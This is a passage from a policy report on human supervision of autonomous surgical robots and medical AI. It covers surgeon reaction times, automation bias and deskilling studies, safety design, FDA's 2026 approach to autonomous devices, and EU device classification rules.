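The cutter reaches the nerve after two seconds, while the surgeon is still working out what is happening. A surgeon who presses the button as soon as anything looks odd stops the cutter 1.5 seconds sooner, but by then it is just touching the nerve, and many such stops would be false alarms. If the surgeon glances away for two seconds, the cutter travels another 4 mm.

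Slowing the robot down would help. Once the deviation is visible, surgeon and machine need three more seconds to stop the cutter, so it travels 1 + 3*v* millimetres in total, where *v* is its speed in millimetres per second. To stop short of the nerve, the robot would have to cut at less than 1 mm per second. An automatic halt as soon as the robot was 1 mm off its path would help more, because the robot would then stop after 1.4 mm. This works only if the robot's estimate of its own position is correct. After a bad registration, it would not detect that it had left the path.

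Sedation machines and insulin pumps usually give a clinician minutes or hours to step in, rather than seconds, so supervision is a much more effective safeguard for some devices than for others. In describing FDA's risks of autonomy, Agler warns that a machine may carry out an error before the user can interrupt it.

### Few tests of takeover in surgery

The example uses assumed times because measured times for surgeons are hard to find. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* calls time the most crucial factor in a handover but reports that handover is rarely tested in surgical automation. Researchers test the human-machine interface much more often in self-driving cars.

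In *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, 15 licensed drivers sat at the console of a da Vinci surgical robot and took over a simulated car in an emergency. Some alarms were false, and sometimes a car was coming the other way. The researchers paused the simulation to ask the drivers what was happening around them, a standard test of situation awareness. Surgical researchers could copy this method, but the drivers' performance is weak evidence of how fast a surgeon would react to a misplaced blade.

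Experience may also affect when people step in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people supervise a robot as it explored four simulated tunnels. Participants could send the robot new waypoints when they thought it was in trouble, and novices, intermediates and experts differed in when they did so. If surgeons differ in the same way, a manufacturer that tests its stop button only on experts will learn little about when less experienced surgeons would press it.

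*Team members’ reflections in debriefings after simulated robot-assisted surgery* reports a concern that surgeons who sit at a console away from the patient can lose track of the situation, even when they control every movement. An autonomous robot could make this problem worse, because the surgeon would no longer be guiding the instruments either.

Real operations provide a little more evidence. Surgeons took over when ROBODOC failed in the Honl trial, and when a safety limit stopped the robot in one rabbit in Yee and colleagues' study. Taking over is much easier when the machine has clearly stopped working. Nobody stepped in to prevent the torn tendons in the Honl trial, probably because the surgeons did not notice the damage while the robot was cutting.

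### Approving a wrong plan

If a robot must wait for a clinician's approval before it acts, the clinician doesn't have to react quickly enough to stop it. But the clinician still has to reject the proposed action when it is wrong, and automation bias, the tendency to defer to automated output, makes this less likely. Most experiments on automation bias concern diagnosis.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 doctors had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group got error-free suggestions, and the other got suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, and those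 given the flawed advice did significantly worse.

The trial shows that bad advice can still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training. The comparison group had good advice, which may have raised its scores, so the trial does not show that bad advice is worse than none. But some doctors never consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the errors was probably larger than the average effect.

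*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes another experiment, a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that did include a baseline. Wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy significantly below that baseline. According to the review, correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely. This presumably refers to odds, since a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold.

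More experienced clinicians may be better at resisting automation bias. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a randomised experiment on breast imaging, residents with more training had much lower odds of it (odds ratio 0.09). The experiment included only 20 residents, so the size of this effect is very uncertain, and they read written descriptions of scans rather than the scans themselves.

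A surgeon who reviews a robot's plan is in a similar position to these doctors. The review of medical education adds that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to check. A surgeon can quickly compare a proposed landmark with the live ultrasound image, but would find it much harder to check an implant angle that software calculated from thousands of earlier patients. Showing the machine's reasons does not reliably solve this, because explanations sometimes make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

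### Do clinicians lose skill when AI helps them?

A supervisor who takes over also needs the skill to do the job. The best-known evidence that this skill may fade comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible polyps on the screen as the doctor inspects the bowel. Doctors look especially for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI in late 2021. Once they had introduced it, the centres used AI on some days and not on others. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of the colonoscopies without AI before the introduction and 22.4% after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had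 done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

The fall could be real, but AI may not have caused it. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for other patients. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and busier doctors may look less carefully. The study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this gap important and also suspects that differences between the two groups of patients remain after the researchers' adjustments.

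Two other results in the study invite caution:

- With AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the 28.4% from before its introduction. Either lost skill outweighed the software's help, or something else had changed, such as the patients or the workload.
- The doctors who started highest fell furthest. The five women dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the 14 men from 25.2% to 22.4%. One would expect this pattern if the high starting rates were partly luck, an explanation that Budzyń and colleagues raise for the best-performing centres.

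It is also unclear how much patients were harmed. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per colonoscopy barely changed, but the study was too small to rule out a substantial fall.

A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after they had given it up. (Mori also worked on the Polish study.)

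| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies analysed | 1,443, all without AI | 5,013, with and without AI |
| When doctors worked without AI | On days between AI-assisted ones | After AI had gone |
| What counted as a success | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Experienced doctors, before and after | 28.4%, 22.4% | 28.3%, 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors, before and after | Not studied | 31.9%, 36.3% |

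The two studies do not necessarily conflict. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors work without AI again. Their result for experienced doctors is also compatible with a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The Polish study is more relevant to surgical robots, because a surgeon who takes over in an emergency will usually have been relying on the robot until then.

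Other studies found no such loss. Pedersen and colleagues cite three years of data from Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced, although growing experience could have hidden a loss. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who trained with AI did better later, but they studied only six doctors.

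van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, argue that some loss may be acceptable. If a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and can pay more attention to the rest. This is reasonable for a tool that fails rarely and obviously, but it is dangerous if the hospital is counting on the same doctor to catch the tool's mistakes. In a reply printed with the letter, the Polish researchers describe their own work as hypothesis-generating, which seems the right weight to give it.

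### When the machine corrects the person

Human control is not always the safer option. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. (If AI erodes unaided skill, as the Polish researchers suspect, part of that gap may come from worse performance in the comparison groups.)

Automation can also make surgeons more accurate. In *Evaluation of (Shared) Autonomy in Robot‐Assisted Vitreoretinal Surgery Using a Surgical Model*, expert eye surgeons positioned an instrument in a model eye more accurately when they shared control with a robot, although some found the work more demanding. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (2025) reviews small laboratory studies of robots that move the camera for the surgeon. One of these robots cut task time by about 25% and reduced the workload of its ten users.

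But the benefit depends on the task. *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026), a virtual-reality study of a robotic arm on the Moon, found that autonomous execution was more accurate for rough placement and manual control for precise placement. Participants chose targets by looking at them, so imprecise eye tracking may explain part of the difference. The eye surgeons had the opposite result in a task that demands great precision. Whether the robot can locate its target better than the person can probably matters more than how precise the task is.

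A physical constraint such as Mako's boundary also works when the surgeon hasn't noticed where the saw is heading, provided the registration is right.

### Designs that give the supervisor a chance

The worked example shows that automatic limits on movement and speed are useful because they either stop the machine within a fraction of a second or give the surgeon extra seconds to respond. Some other measures make the surgeon's task easier.

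One is to have the robot request help. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) points out that a person who must decide when to intervene has to watch continuously and guess what the robot will do next. The researchers had a da Vinci research robot estimate its uncertainty as it handled soft tissue, and hand over to a person when the uncertainty was high. The robot can then detect errors for the supervisor, but only those where its estimated uncertainty is high. If it mistakes the main bile duct for the cystic duct and its estimated uncertainty is low, it will not request help. The robot should also pause when it makes a request, since the surgeon in the example would need almost two seconds to understand, decide and press the button.

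An alarm can also use fixed limits. *Context-aware Monitoring in Robotic Surgery* (2019) describes a system that warns the surgeon when a movement breaks a safety limit for that part of the task. Early results were encouraging, but they came from a few trials of one task on a laboratory bench, performed by people who were not expert users of the robot. The researchers also had not worked out how best to warn a surgical team.

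Stopping is not always safe, as with the Mobi insulin pumps, so the designer has to work out which state is safe at each point in the procedure. The machine has to reach that state without waiting for a person.

Approval works best if it is required rarely and at the right moments. Only two of the 17 tasks SRT-H performs on a gallbladder are cuts. A surgeon could approve just those two, checking the tube and the clips each time, and leave the reversible steps to the robot. Two surgical experiments in *Communication Modalities for Supervised Teleoperation in Highly Dexterous Tasks* (2017) support this division of work. A simple horizontal incision went best with little supervision, while more complex tasks went better with more human involvement, though they took longer.

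Hospitals can help supervising clinicians stay able to step in. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate records of how clinicians perform with and without it. Nurses and assistants can also tell a surgeon at a console what is happening around the patient.

### Which form the evidence supports

The strongest argument is for requiring a clinician's approval before an irreversible step, provided the clinician can check the proposal against something other than the machine's output, such as a live image or a known landmark. The experiments on wrong advice suggest that without such a check, many clinicians will accept a bad plan, and their approval will add little protection.

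A surgeon's ability to interrupt the robot is useful when harm develops slowly or the robot has already stopped itself. It is a poor main safeguard against fast errors, because even an attentive surgeon may need several seconds to intervene. Automatic limits have to provide most of the protection against those, with the surgeon as a backup.

Naming a responsible clinician may help an injured patient claim compensation, and it gives that clinician a reason to choose devices carefully. But a clinician who isn't watching cannot stop an error, so a regulator has no good reason to count naming one as a safeguard during the procedure.

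None of these studies compared patient injuries with and without a supervisor, and such a trial would often be unethical. A manufacturer could still test its own claim fairly cheaply in simulated operations. Once surgeons had used the robot long enough to trust it, the manufacturer could introduce faults without warning and measure how far the instrument travelled before the surgeons stopped it.

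## How the FDA weighs autonomy in 2026

The FDA has no general rule on how much a medical device may do without a person. In 2026 it explained parts of its thinking in an official's talk, a draft guidance on surgical robots and a discussion paper on generative AI, and it scheduled a public workshop on autonomous robots for December. None of these binds manufacturers, and the draft guidance excludes autonomous robots, so manufacturers still have to infer much of the FDA's position from the devices it authorises.

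### The benefits and risks on FDA's list

At a US military health research meeting on 4 August 2026, Agler, a deputy director of the FDA office that reviews surgical devices, defined autonomous devices as those that can perform certain tasks or make decisions with limited or no human intervention. This definition covers much more than robots, and her examples include insulin pumps that adjust the dose, implants that correct an abnormal heart rhythm, and imaging software that helps a doctor find abnormalities but does nothing to the patient.

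The benefits she lists are all possibilities rather than findings. A machine may perform a task more consistently than a person, especially one who is tired or stressed. Self-adjusting ventilators could let each caregiver look after more patients in a pandemic, and AI guidance for ultrasound could help at a military base that has no expert. An autonomous device can more easily improve care in such places, because the alternative is an overstretched or untrained clinician.

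FDA's 2018 list of factors for 510(k) reviews does not mention human control. Agler's list of risks does, and four of its six entries concern the person using the machine. She also lists the kinds of test that could help, without matching them to particular risks. One reasonable way to match them is this:

| Risk on Agler's list | A test that could reveal it |
|---|---|
| The machine carries out an error before the user can interrupt it | Human factors testing with faults that users do not expect |
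| The user loses track of the patient or the device | Human factors testing in which users suddenly have to take over |
| The user follows the machine when it is wrong | Human factors testing with deliberately wrong outputs |
| The user distrusts the machine and rejects good advice | Clinical study that records how often users override it |
| The machine does not adapt to unusual anatomy or an unexpected patient state | Algorithm validation and clinical study in such patients |
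| The patient is harmed, for instance by bleeding or a wrong dose | Bench, animal and clinical studies |

Agler calls these tests "mitigations", which is slightly misleading because a test measures a risk without reducing it. For example, if a human factors test shows that surgeons need three seconds to stop a cutter, patients become safer only when the manufacturer slows the cutter or adds an automatic limit.

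She concludes that the FDA regulates autonomous devices according to risk. She gives no method for weighing fewer complications against less human control, so reviewers still have to make that judgement for each device.

### When more autonomy means a harder route

Agler warned developers that a class II device may need a PMA if they add autonomy that raises a different question of safety than the predicate did. A De Novo grant remains possible if the risk is low or moderate.

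In practice, FDA has often avoided requiring a PMA for autonomous devices. TSolution One mills bone by itself, and HYDROS proposes part of its own cutting plan, yet both went through 510(k). Insulin controllers moved from class III to class II. Developers should therefore plan for a possible PMA without assuming that autonomy will require one. They can ask FDA before they design their trials, because a company that learns late that it needs a PMA may have to run another trial. Agler gives 70 days as the usual limit for written feedback.

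Human control has a more direct legal effect on software that only gives advice. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, such software is not a medical device at all if it meets four conditions, which Agler summarises:

- It does not acquire or process medical images or signals from the body.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional.
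- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation.

Software that gives clinicians enough information to check its advice can therefore avoid FDA review. But the condition requires only that clinicians be able to check the advice, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that many will not. The exclusion also rarely applies in the operating theatre. A navigation system such as TruDi fails the first condition because it processes scans, and advice that a clinician must act on immediately does not qualify either.

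An autonomous product can also fall outside FDA oversight if its risk is low. Agler's example is an AI app that coaches people to sleep better, which may need no review as long as it doesn't claim to diagnose or treat a disease.

### A draft guidance that leaves out autonomous robots

In late September 2026, the FDA published draft guidance on what companies should submit before they sell a "robotically-assisted surgical device". It appears to be the first formal guidance on the subject from the FDA's device centre, according to Medmarc, although surgeons have used robots for more than 30 years.

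The draft is 50 pages long (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). The FDA sets out criteria for system stability, latency (the delay between the surgeon's hand and the instrument), control of the instrument's movement and position, and the surgeon's view. Other parts cover software, wireless links, cybersecurity, sterilisation, clinical data, labelling and training. Most of these would also matter for an autonomous robot, and the FDA acknowledges that some of its recommendations may be relevant to such systems.

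The scope of the draft is narrower than its title suggests. Medmarc reports that it covers software-controlled systems that a surgeon operates from a console in the same room as the patient, under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. It excludes three groups:

- autonomous robotic systems;
- systems whose console is outside the operating room where the patient lies, whether it is next door or in another city;
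- robotic catheters that help place or use devices inside the body.

The stroke robots that ARPA-H is funding could fall into all three groups. Their developers will get little direct help from the draft, even though autonomous robots might do the most good in treating stroke.

The word "supervision" makes this definition difficult to apply. On its public page *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, FDA says that a robotically assisted device "is not actually a robot because it cannot perform surgery without direct human control". The bone-milling TSolution One does not fit that description well. The draft seems to cover such a machine because it includes the word "supervision", but it also seems to exclude it because it leaves out autonomous systems. FDA could settle this in the final version by stating which functions make a system autonomous.

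A company can still apply through 510(k), De Novo or PMA for a robot that the guidance excludes, but it has less idea in advance of what FDA will accept. The maker of a robot like SRT-H, for example, would not learn from the draft how many operations the robot must complete or how to count takeovers by the surgeon. The surgical society SAGES also complained in its 2025 draft white paper that the field lacks clinically relevant, validated performance measures for intelligent instruments.

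The comments on the draft have been about more ordinary matters, with industry and patient groups asking FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements, align the draft with its other guidance, and answer questions about animal testing and simulation, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*. The questions about simulation are the most relevant to autonomy, because developers of autonomous robots will want to count simulated operations as evidence, and FDA will have to decide how far to trust that evidence.

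### Two axes for generative AI

FDA went further on autonomy in a discussion paper about software, published on 18 August 2026. The paper had 26 questions on how FDA might regulate devices that use generative AI, and FDA took comments until 19 October. Generative AI produces open-ended outputs such as text or images, and can give different answers to the same question. When MedTech Dive examined the subject, FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none with generative AI.

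*Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* has no legal force. FDA states on the paper's web page that it is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. The paper could still influence how the agency regulates robots, because some laboratory robots already use the same kind of neural network as chatbots.

FDA suggests judging the risk of each function on two axes. One is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. The other is what the software does and how independently it acts, with four positions:

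| Position | Example |
|---|---|
| Informational, non-directive | Gives a risk score for future heart disease |
| Informational, action-directing | Strongly advises the user to seek emergency care |
| Action-taking, supervised by a health professional | Drafts a drug order that a doctor must approve |
| Action-taking, fully autonomous | Prescribes the drug itself |

(The risk score and the emergency advice are examples from Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*. Autonomous prescribing comes from Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), and the drafted order is an illustration.)

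The boundaries between these positions are not sharp. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output becomes more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "recommend". A conversation can begin with general information and end with an instruction. FDA is also considering whether telling patients to talk to their doctor makes an output less directive. This advice probably makes little difference to a frightened patient who has just read a confident answer.

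FDA needs both axes because a device that acts more independently can do less harm when it makes a mistake. Two surgical products show this, though neither is a generative AI device, so they only illustrate the method. TruDi's path function suggests a route through the sinuses but moves nothing, so it belongs among the informational functions, probably the action-directing ones. A wrong route could still lead the surgeon into the skull base or an artery. Maestro, Moon Surgical's robot, is further along the activity axis because it moves the camera in keyhole surgery under the surgeon's supervision, but its mistakes usually cause only a poor view for a few seconds.

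FDA has not said which of these positions deserves more scrutiny. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA's paper does not specify how much evidence each region of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to classes I, II and III. A company can therefore place its product on the grid without knowing what FDA will ask for.

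The grid also omits how often the software is wrong. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the two axes to the standard method of risk analysis, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. As oversight falls, a given error is more likely to reach the patient. But a highly accurate autonomous system may harm fewer people than a much less accurate one supervised by a doctor. The omission is reasonable if FDA uses the grid only to decide how much evidence to require, since nobody knows the true error rate before testing. Using the grid as the final measure of risk would be a mistake, because then no amount of accuracy could offset a system's autonomy.

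Industry seems fairly content with the two-axis structure. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and AI developers, calls it "a meaningful conceptual advance" in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) and supports using a refined version to set expectations for evidence. The Chamber also warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay useful products or discourage investment.

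### Testing software somewhat as one tests a doctor

A reviewer cannot test a generative system on every question a user might ask. FDA observes that nobody tests doctors on every case they may meet either. Examiners test doctors' knowledge and reasoning, and senior colleagues then supervise them in practice. The agency is considering a "competency-based approach" that borrows from this process. Lenz describes its two stages.

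Before any use with patients, the manufacturer would benchmark the software on fixed sets of test cases. These would measure its clinical knowledge, analysis and safety behaviour, and test whether it handles cases unlike those in its training.

Clinical confirmation would then show how the software performs in more realistic conditions. The options include running it on past patients' records, having clinicians judge its answers, using actors who play patients, and conducting prospective studies. Another is "shadow deployment", in which the software handles real cases while clinicians treat the patients without using its output. This would suit surgical robots well, because the software could propose each cut during real operations without moving anything, and researchers could count how often it chose the wrong duct.

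Lenz thinks these stages are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do, under new names. She has a point, and renaming the tests does not lower the standard. The FDA would still evaluate the finished product, not only the AI model inside it.

The comparison with doctors has limits. Examiners can assume that a doctor who answers hard questions correctly will also manage easy ones, but AI can fail at something no doctor would get wrong. For instance, Yee and colleagues' software for recognising the stage of an appendix operation agreed with the surgeon only a quarter of the time after a change of endoscope that a doctor would hardly notice. A software fault can also affect more patients than one doctor's blind spot, because it can affect every hospital that installs the same version. However, a manufacturer can test software on thousands of cases before anyone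 uses it, far more than a medical school could test a student on.

### Accepting more uncertainty before sale

The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about benefits and risks and rely more on monitoring after sale (quoted in Axios, *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, 2026). Patients would get useful devices sooner, but less would be known about those devices when the first patients used them.

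Monitoring can detect harms that a trial is too small to show, provided the records are good. Suppose an existing tool seriously injures 1 patient in 1,000 and a new one injures 2. A trial of 115 patients would probably record no injuries with either. After 10,000 operations with the new tool and complete records, the FDA would expect to see about 20 injuries instead of 10, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. But by then about ten more patients would have been injured than with the existing tool. If hospitals reported only one injury in ten, the FDA would expect two reports instead of one and could not conclude anything from the difference.

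FDA's existing reports are closer to that last case. They could not show whether sensing staplers were safer than manual ones, or whether AI had made TruDi more dangerous, because nobody had counted the operations. If the agency accepted weaker evidence before sale, it would have to require better records afterward. It is considering regular repeat benchmarking, clinician review of sampled outputs, and checks for declining performance. A robot's manufacturer would also need to record every use and follow patients long enough to find injuries.

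Repeat testing is particularly important for generative AI because a product can change without its maker changing it. Many products will depend on another company's general-purpose model, which that company may update. According to Covington, FDA is asking how device makers could detect and respond to such updates. An unnoticed update would also make supervision harder, because clinicians learn when to distrust a tool by using it, and that experience may mislead them after the tool changes.

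Lenz notes that FDA's guidance on PMA and De Novo decisions already allows companies to collect evidence on some open questions about effectiveness after a device goes on sale instead of before. In her experience, though, the agency has been reluctant to accept this.

The FDA may also lack the legal power to go much further. It deliberately left that question out of the paper, and outside commentators disagree. Lenz believes the suggested testing before sale fits within existing processes, but the monitoring may require new powers. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) concludes that the whole approach would almost certainly need a change in the law.

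### A self-moving camera and a surgeon-controlled robot

According to Covington, the FDA let companies agree future software changes with it in advance from 2020, years before legislation and formal guidance covered the practice. The agency's approach to autonomy may also change before legislation or guidance does, so its recent authorisations are worth examining.

Maestro uses machine learning to recognise surgical instruments in the camera image, then moves the camera by itself to keep the chosen instrument in the centre. Agler showed it next to an addition to Covidien's Touch Surgery system, which also tracks instruments but only marks on the screen where one has left the view. Both products have 510(k) numbers, so Maestro's autonomous movement did not require a more demanding regulatory route.

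Ottava, Johnson & Johnson's new surgical robot, is less autonomous, since the surgeon controls it from a console. Yet it reached the market in July 2026 through a De Novo grant, the route for devices without a predicate, as MIRA and Versius had before it.

Moon Surgical therefore had to match a predicate, whereas Johnson & Johnson had to justify Ottava on its own benefits and risks. This difference is defensible for the machines as a whole, because a new robot with several instruments inside the abdomen can injure a patient in many more ways than a camera holder can. It is less satisfactory for examining autonomy, because a comparison with an ordinary camera holder may not reveal how often Maestro follows the wrong instrument, or how quickly a surgeon can get the view back when a vessel starts to bleed. The manufacturer would have to test those things separately.

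### Faster review for safer devices

FDA has two voluntary programmes for promising devices, and one of them is the closest thing it has to a reward for safety. Agler gives the main conditions:

| | Breakthrough Devices Program | Safer Technologies Program (STeP) |
|---|---|---|
| Condition it treats or diagnoses | Life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating | Less serious |
| Expected advantage | More effective treatment or diagnosis | Significantly better balance of benefit and risk through a safety innovation |
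| Further requirement | One of four, such as having no approved alternative or offering significant advantages over existing ones | One of four, such as fewer serious adverse events, device failures or use errors |

A company in either programme gets priority review, more frequent contact with FDA and attention from its senior managers. FDA is also more flexible about the design of clinical studies and about which data can wait until after the device goes on sale.

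Autonomy does not qualify or disqualify a device for FDA's Breakthrough programme or STeP. A stroke robot might enter the Breakthrough programme if it could treat people who would otherwise get no thrombectomy. A stapler that reliably did not fire on tissue of the wrong thickness might qualify for STeP, because it would reduce a known use error. The manufacturer could apply before proving this benefit, since STeP requires only a reasonable expectation of it. But it would need to persuade FDA that the stapler improved the overall balance of benefits and risks, so any new danger from unwanted stops would count against the device.

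Neither programme formally lowers the standard of proof. Agler states that STeP speeds up development and review "while preserving the statutory standards", and a Breakthrough device still needs a 510(k), a De Novo grant or a PMA. In practice, flexible timing could mean that FDA knows somewhat less about a device when it goes on sale. A place in either programme is therefore a sign that FDA considers a device promising, not a finding that the device is safer.

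### Where the device ends and medical practice begins

The FDA decides which devices companies may sell and for what purpose, but it does not license surgeons. US law also bars it from interfering when a practitioner uses a legally marketed device to treat a patient for some other condition, so a surgeon may use a robot for an operation the FDA never reviewed.

In *Caution with Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices in Mastectomy*, the FDA warned patients and doctors about using surgical robots to prevent or treat breast cancer, a use for which it had not established their safety and effectiveness. It could also withhold authorisation for that use, but it could not simply forbid surgeons to perform robotic mastectomies.

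Some lawyers thought the FDA was already going too far. The agency used to clear surgical robots as general tools, for tasks such as cutting and grasping, but now clears new ones for specific operations. Shapiro and Mullen (2021), in *FDA Issues Unsupported Safety Warning Regarding Surgical Robots for Cancer Treatment*, object that the agency treats the robots almost like therapies responsible for long-term results. Their objection is fairly strong for a robot that only follows the surgeon's hands, because the result depends largely on how the surgeon operates.

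It becomes weaker as robots make more of the decisions. A surgeon's decision about where to cut belongs to medical practice, but when software proposes the cut, as in HYDROS, or a robot like SRT-H chooses and makes each movement, part of that decision becomes a function of the device. Autonomy therefore gives the FDA more to review even if the law stays the same, and makes it more reasonable for the agency to ask how patients fare after a specific operation.

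Autonomy also makes uses the FDA hasn't reviewed more dangerous. A surgeon who uses a hand instrument on a different organ can adapt to the anatomy, but a robot trained only on gallbladders may not be able to. The FDA could ask the manufacturer to have the software block procedures on any other organ. With a simple instrument, the agency can do little more than require a warning on the label.

The FDA can come closer to controlling medical practice when it attaches conditions to an approval, as when it required an anaesthesia professional on site for Sedasys. Those conditions applied to the sale and use of one device and gave the agency no power over sedation in general.

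### The December workshop and the next guidance

FDA scheduled a public workshop on autonomous and remotely operated robots for 2 and 3 December 2026, open to people in the room and online. In *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), FDA invited manufacturers, clinicians, patients and the public to describe their experience with robots that interact with patients. (FDA's late 2026 pages may call AI "Super Intelligence", a term that federal agencies have adopted under an executive order.)

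FDA asked basic questions. According to Medmarc, they covered terminology, the main technical considerations, the probable benefits and risks of each capability, and what future policy should take into account, including for robots still in development. Since FDA is still asking for help with terminology, it is probably not close to setting numerical requirements for evidence. The terminology matters because it determines whether a bone-milling robot counts as autonomous or merely supervised, and therefore whether the September draft applies to it.

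The workshop covered both remote surgery and autonomous robots, which change human control in different ways. A surgeon who operates from another city still controls every movement, and the main new danger is a delayed or broken connection. An autonomous robot may need no connection, but it makes decisions that a surgeon would otherwise make. Some robots will combine remote control and autonomy, for instance by continuing a task or moving to a safe position when the connection fails.

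FDA listed guidance on surgical robots as "under construction" in its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* and published the draft in late September, just before that fiscal year ended. It has since made guidance on AI and surgical robots a priority for fiscal 2027, which began in October, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The obvious next step is to finish the September draft, but unless FDA widens the draft's scope, autonomous robots would still have no guidance of their own.

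Those robots may have to wait much longer. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years after that, according to Covington. Two other items on the 2026 list, on the use of clinical data in 510(k) submissions and on general versus specific intended uses, could affect autonomous robots sooner. Under a stricter policy on either, the FDA could require more evidence from patients for a self-moving tool, even if the guidance didn't mention autonomy.

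## European rules on closed-loop devices and human oversight

In late 2026, FDA was still asking for help with terminology for autonomous robots, but the European Union already had two laws that deal with autonomy. The Medical Device Regulation puts closed-loop treatment devices in its highest risk class. The AI Act will require manufacturers to design many AI devices so that a person can oversee them. Neither law uses the levels from 0 to 5, and each covers some devices that the other does not.

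### How a device gets its class

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest risk to highest. The manufacturer classifies its own device, and national authorities can challenge the result. The MDCG (2021), a group of experts from those authorities, describes 22 classification rules, based on factors such as the device's purpose, how invasive it is and whether it has a power source. If several rules apply, the strictest one determines the class.

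A notified body must assess any device in class IIa or above before it is sold. Notified bodies are independent organisations, often private companies, that a government has authorised to check products. For class IIb, they can usually examine the technical files of only a representative sample of a company's devices. They examine the files of every class III device, and the manufacturer must normally run a clinical investigation.

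These rules matter most for robots and their software:

- **Rule 9** covers treatment devices that deliver energy to the body. They are in class IIa, or IIb if the energy is potentially hazardous. Devices that control active implants are in class III, a provision that BSI lists among the additions of 2017.
- **Rule 11** covers software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. According to the text that Lexaris reproduces, it is in class IIa, but in IIb if those decisions could lead to serious deterioration or surgery, and in III if they could lead to death or irreversible deterioration.
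- **Rule 22** covers treatment devices with a built-in diagnostic function that "significantly determines the patient management by the device". They are in class III. NAMSA's *MDCG Releases Guidance on Classification of Medical Devices* gives the rule's own examples, which are closed-loop systems and automated external defibrillators.

Software that drives a device takes the class of that device, as Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)* shows, and Rule 11 matters mainly for stand-alone software. A stand-alone program that only recommends where to cut could therefore be in a higher class than a robot that does the cutting. The program could be in class III, because a bad decision could kill the patient, while the robot and its software may be in class IIb.

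The experts revised their guidance in April 2026, including the parts on Rules 9 and 22. According to RAPS, the revision added examples and updated terms without significantly changing how the rules work.

### Two devices classified

One example is a robot that a surgeon operates from a console and that cuts with electric current. Another is an insulin system that reads a glucose sensor and adjusts the dose by itself.

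| Step | Console robot | Closed-loop insulin system |
|---|---|---|
| What does it do to the body? | Delivers energy in a potentially hazardous way | Delivers a drug in a potentially hazardous way |
| Class on that basis | IIb (Rule 9) | IIb (Rule 12, on devices that administer drugs) |
| Does a built-in diagnostic function largely determine the treatment? | No, the surgeon looks at the image and decides | Yes, the glucose reading sets the dose |
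| Class under Rule 22 | Rule does not apply | III |
| Result | IIb | III |

A robot's class can change with its intended purpose. For instance, instruments meant for direct contact with the heart or the brain can be in class III under the rules on invasive devices. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy, says surgical robots are typically in class IIb or III.

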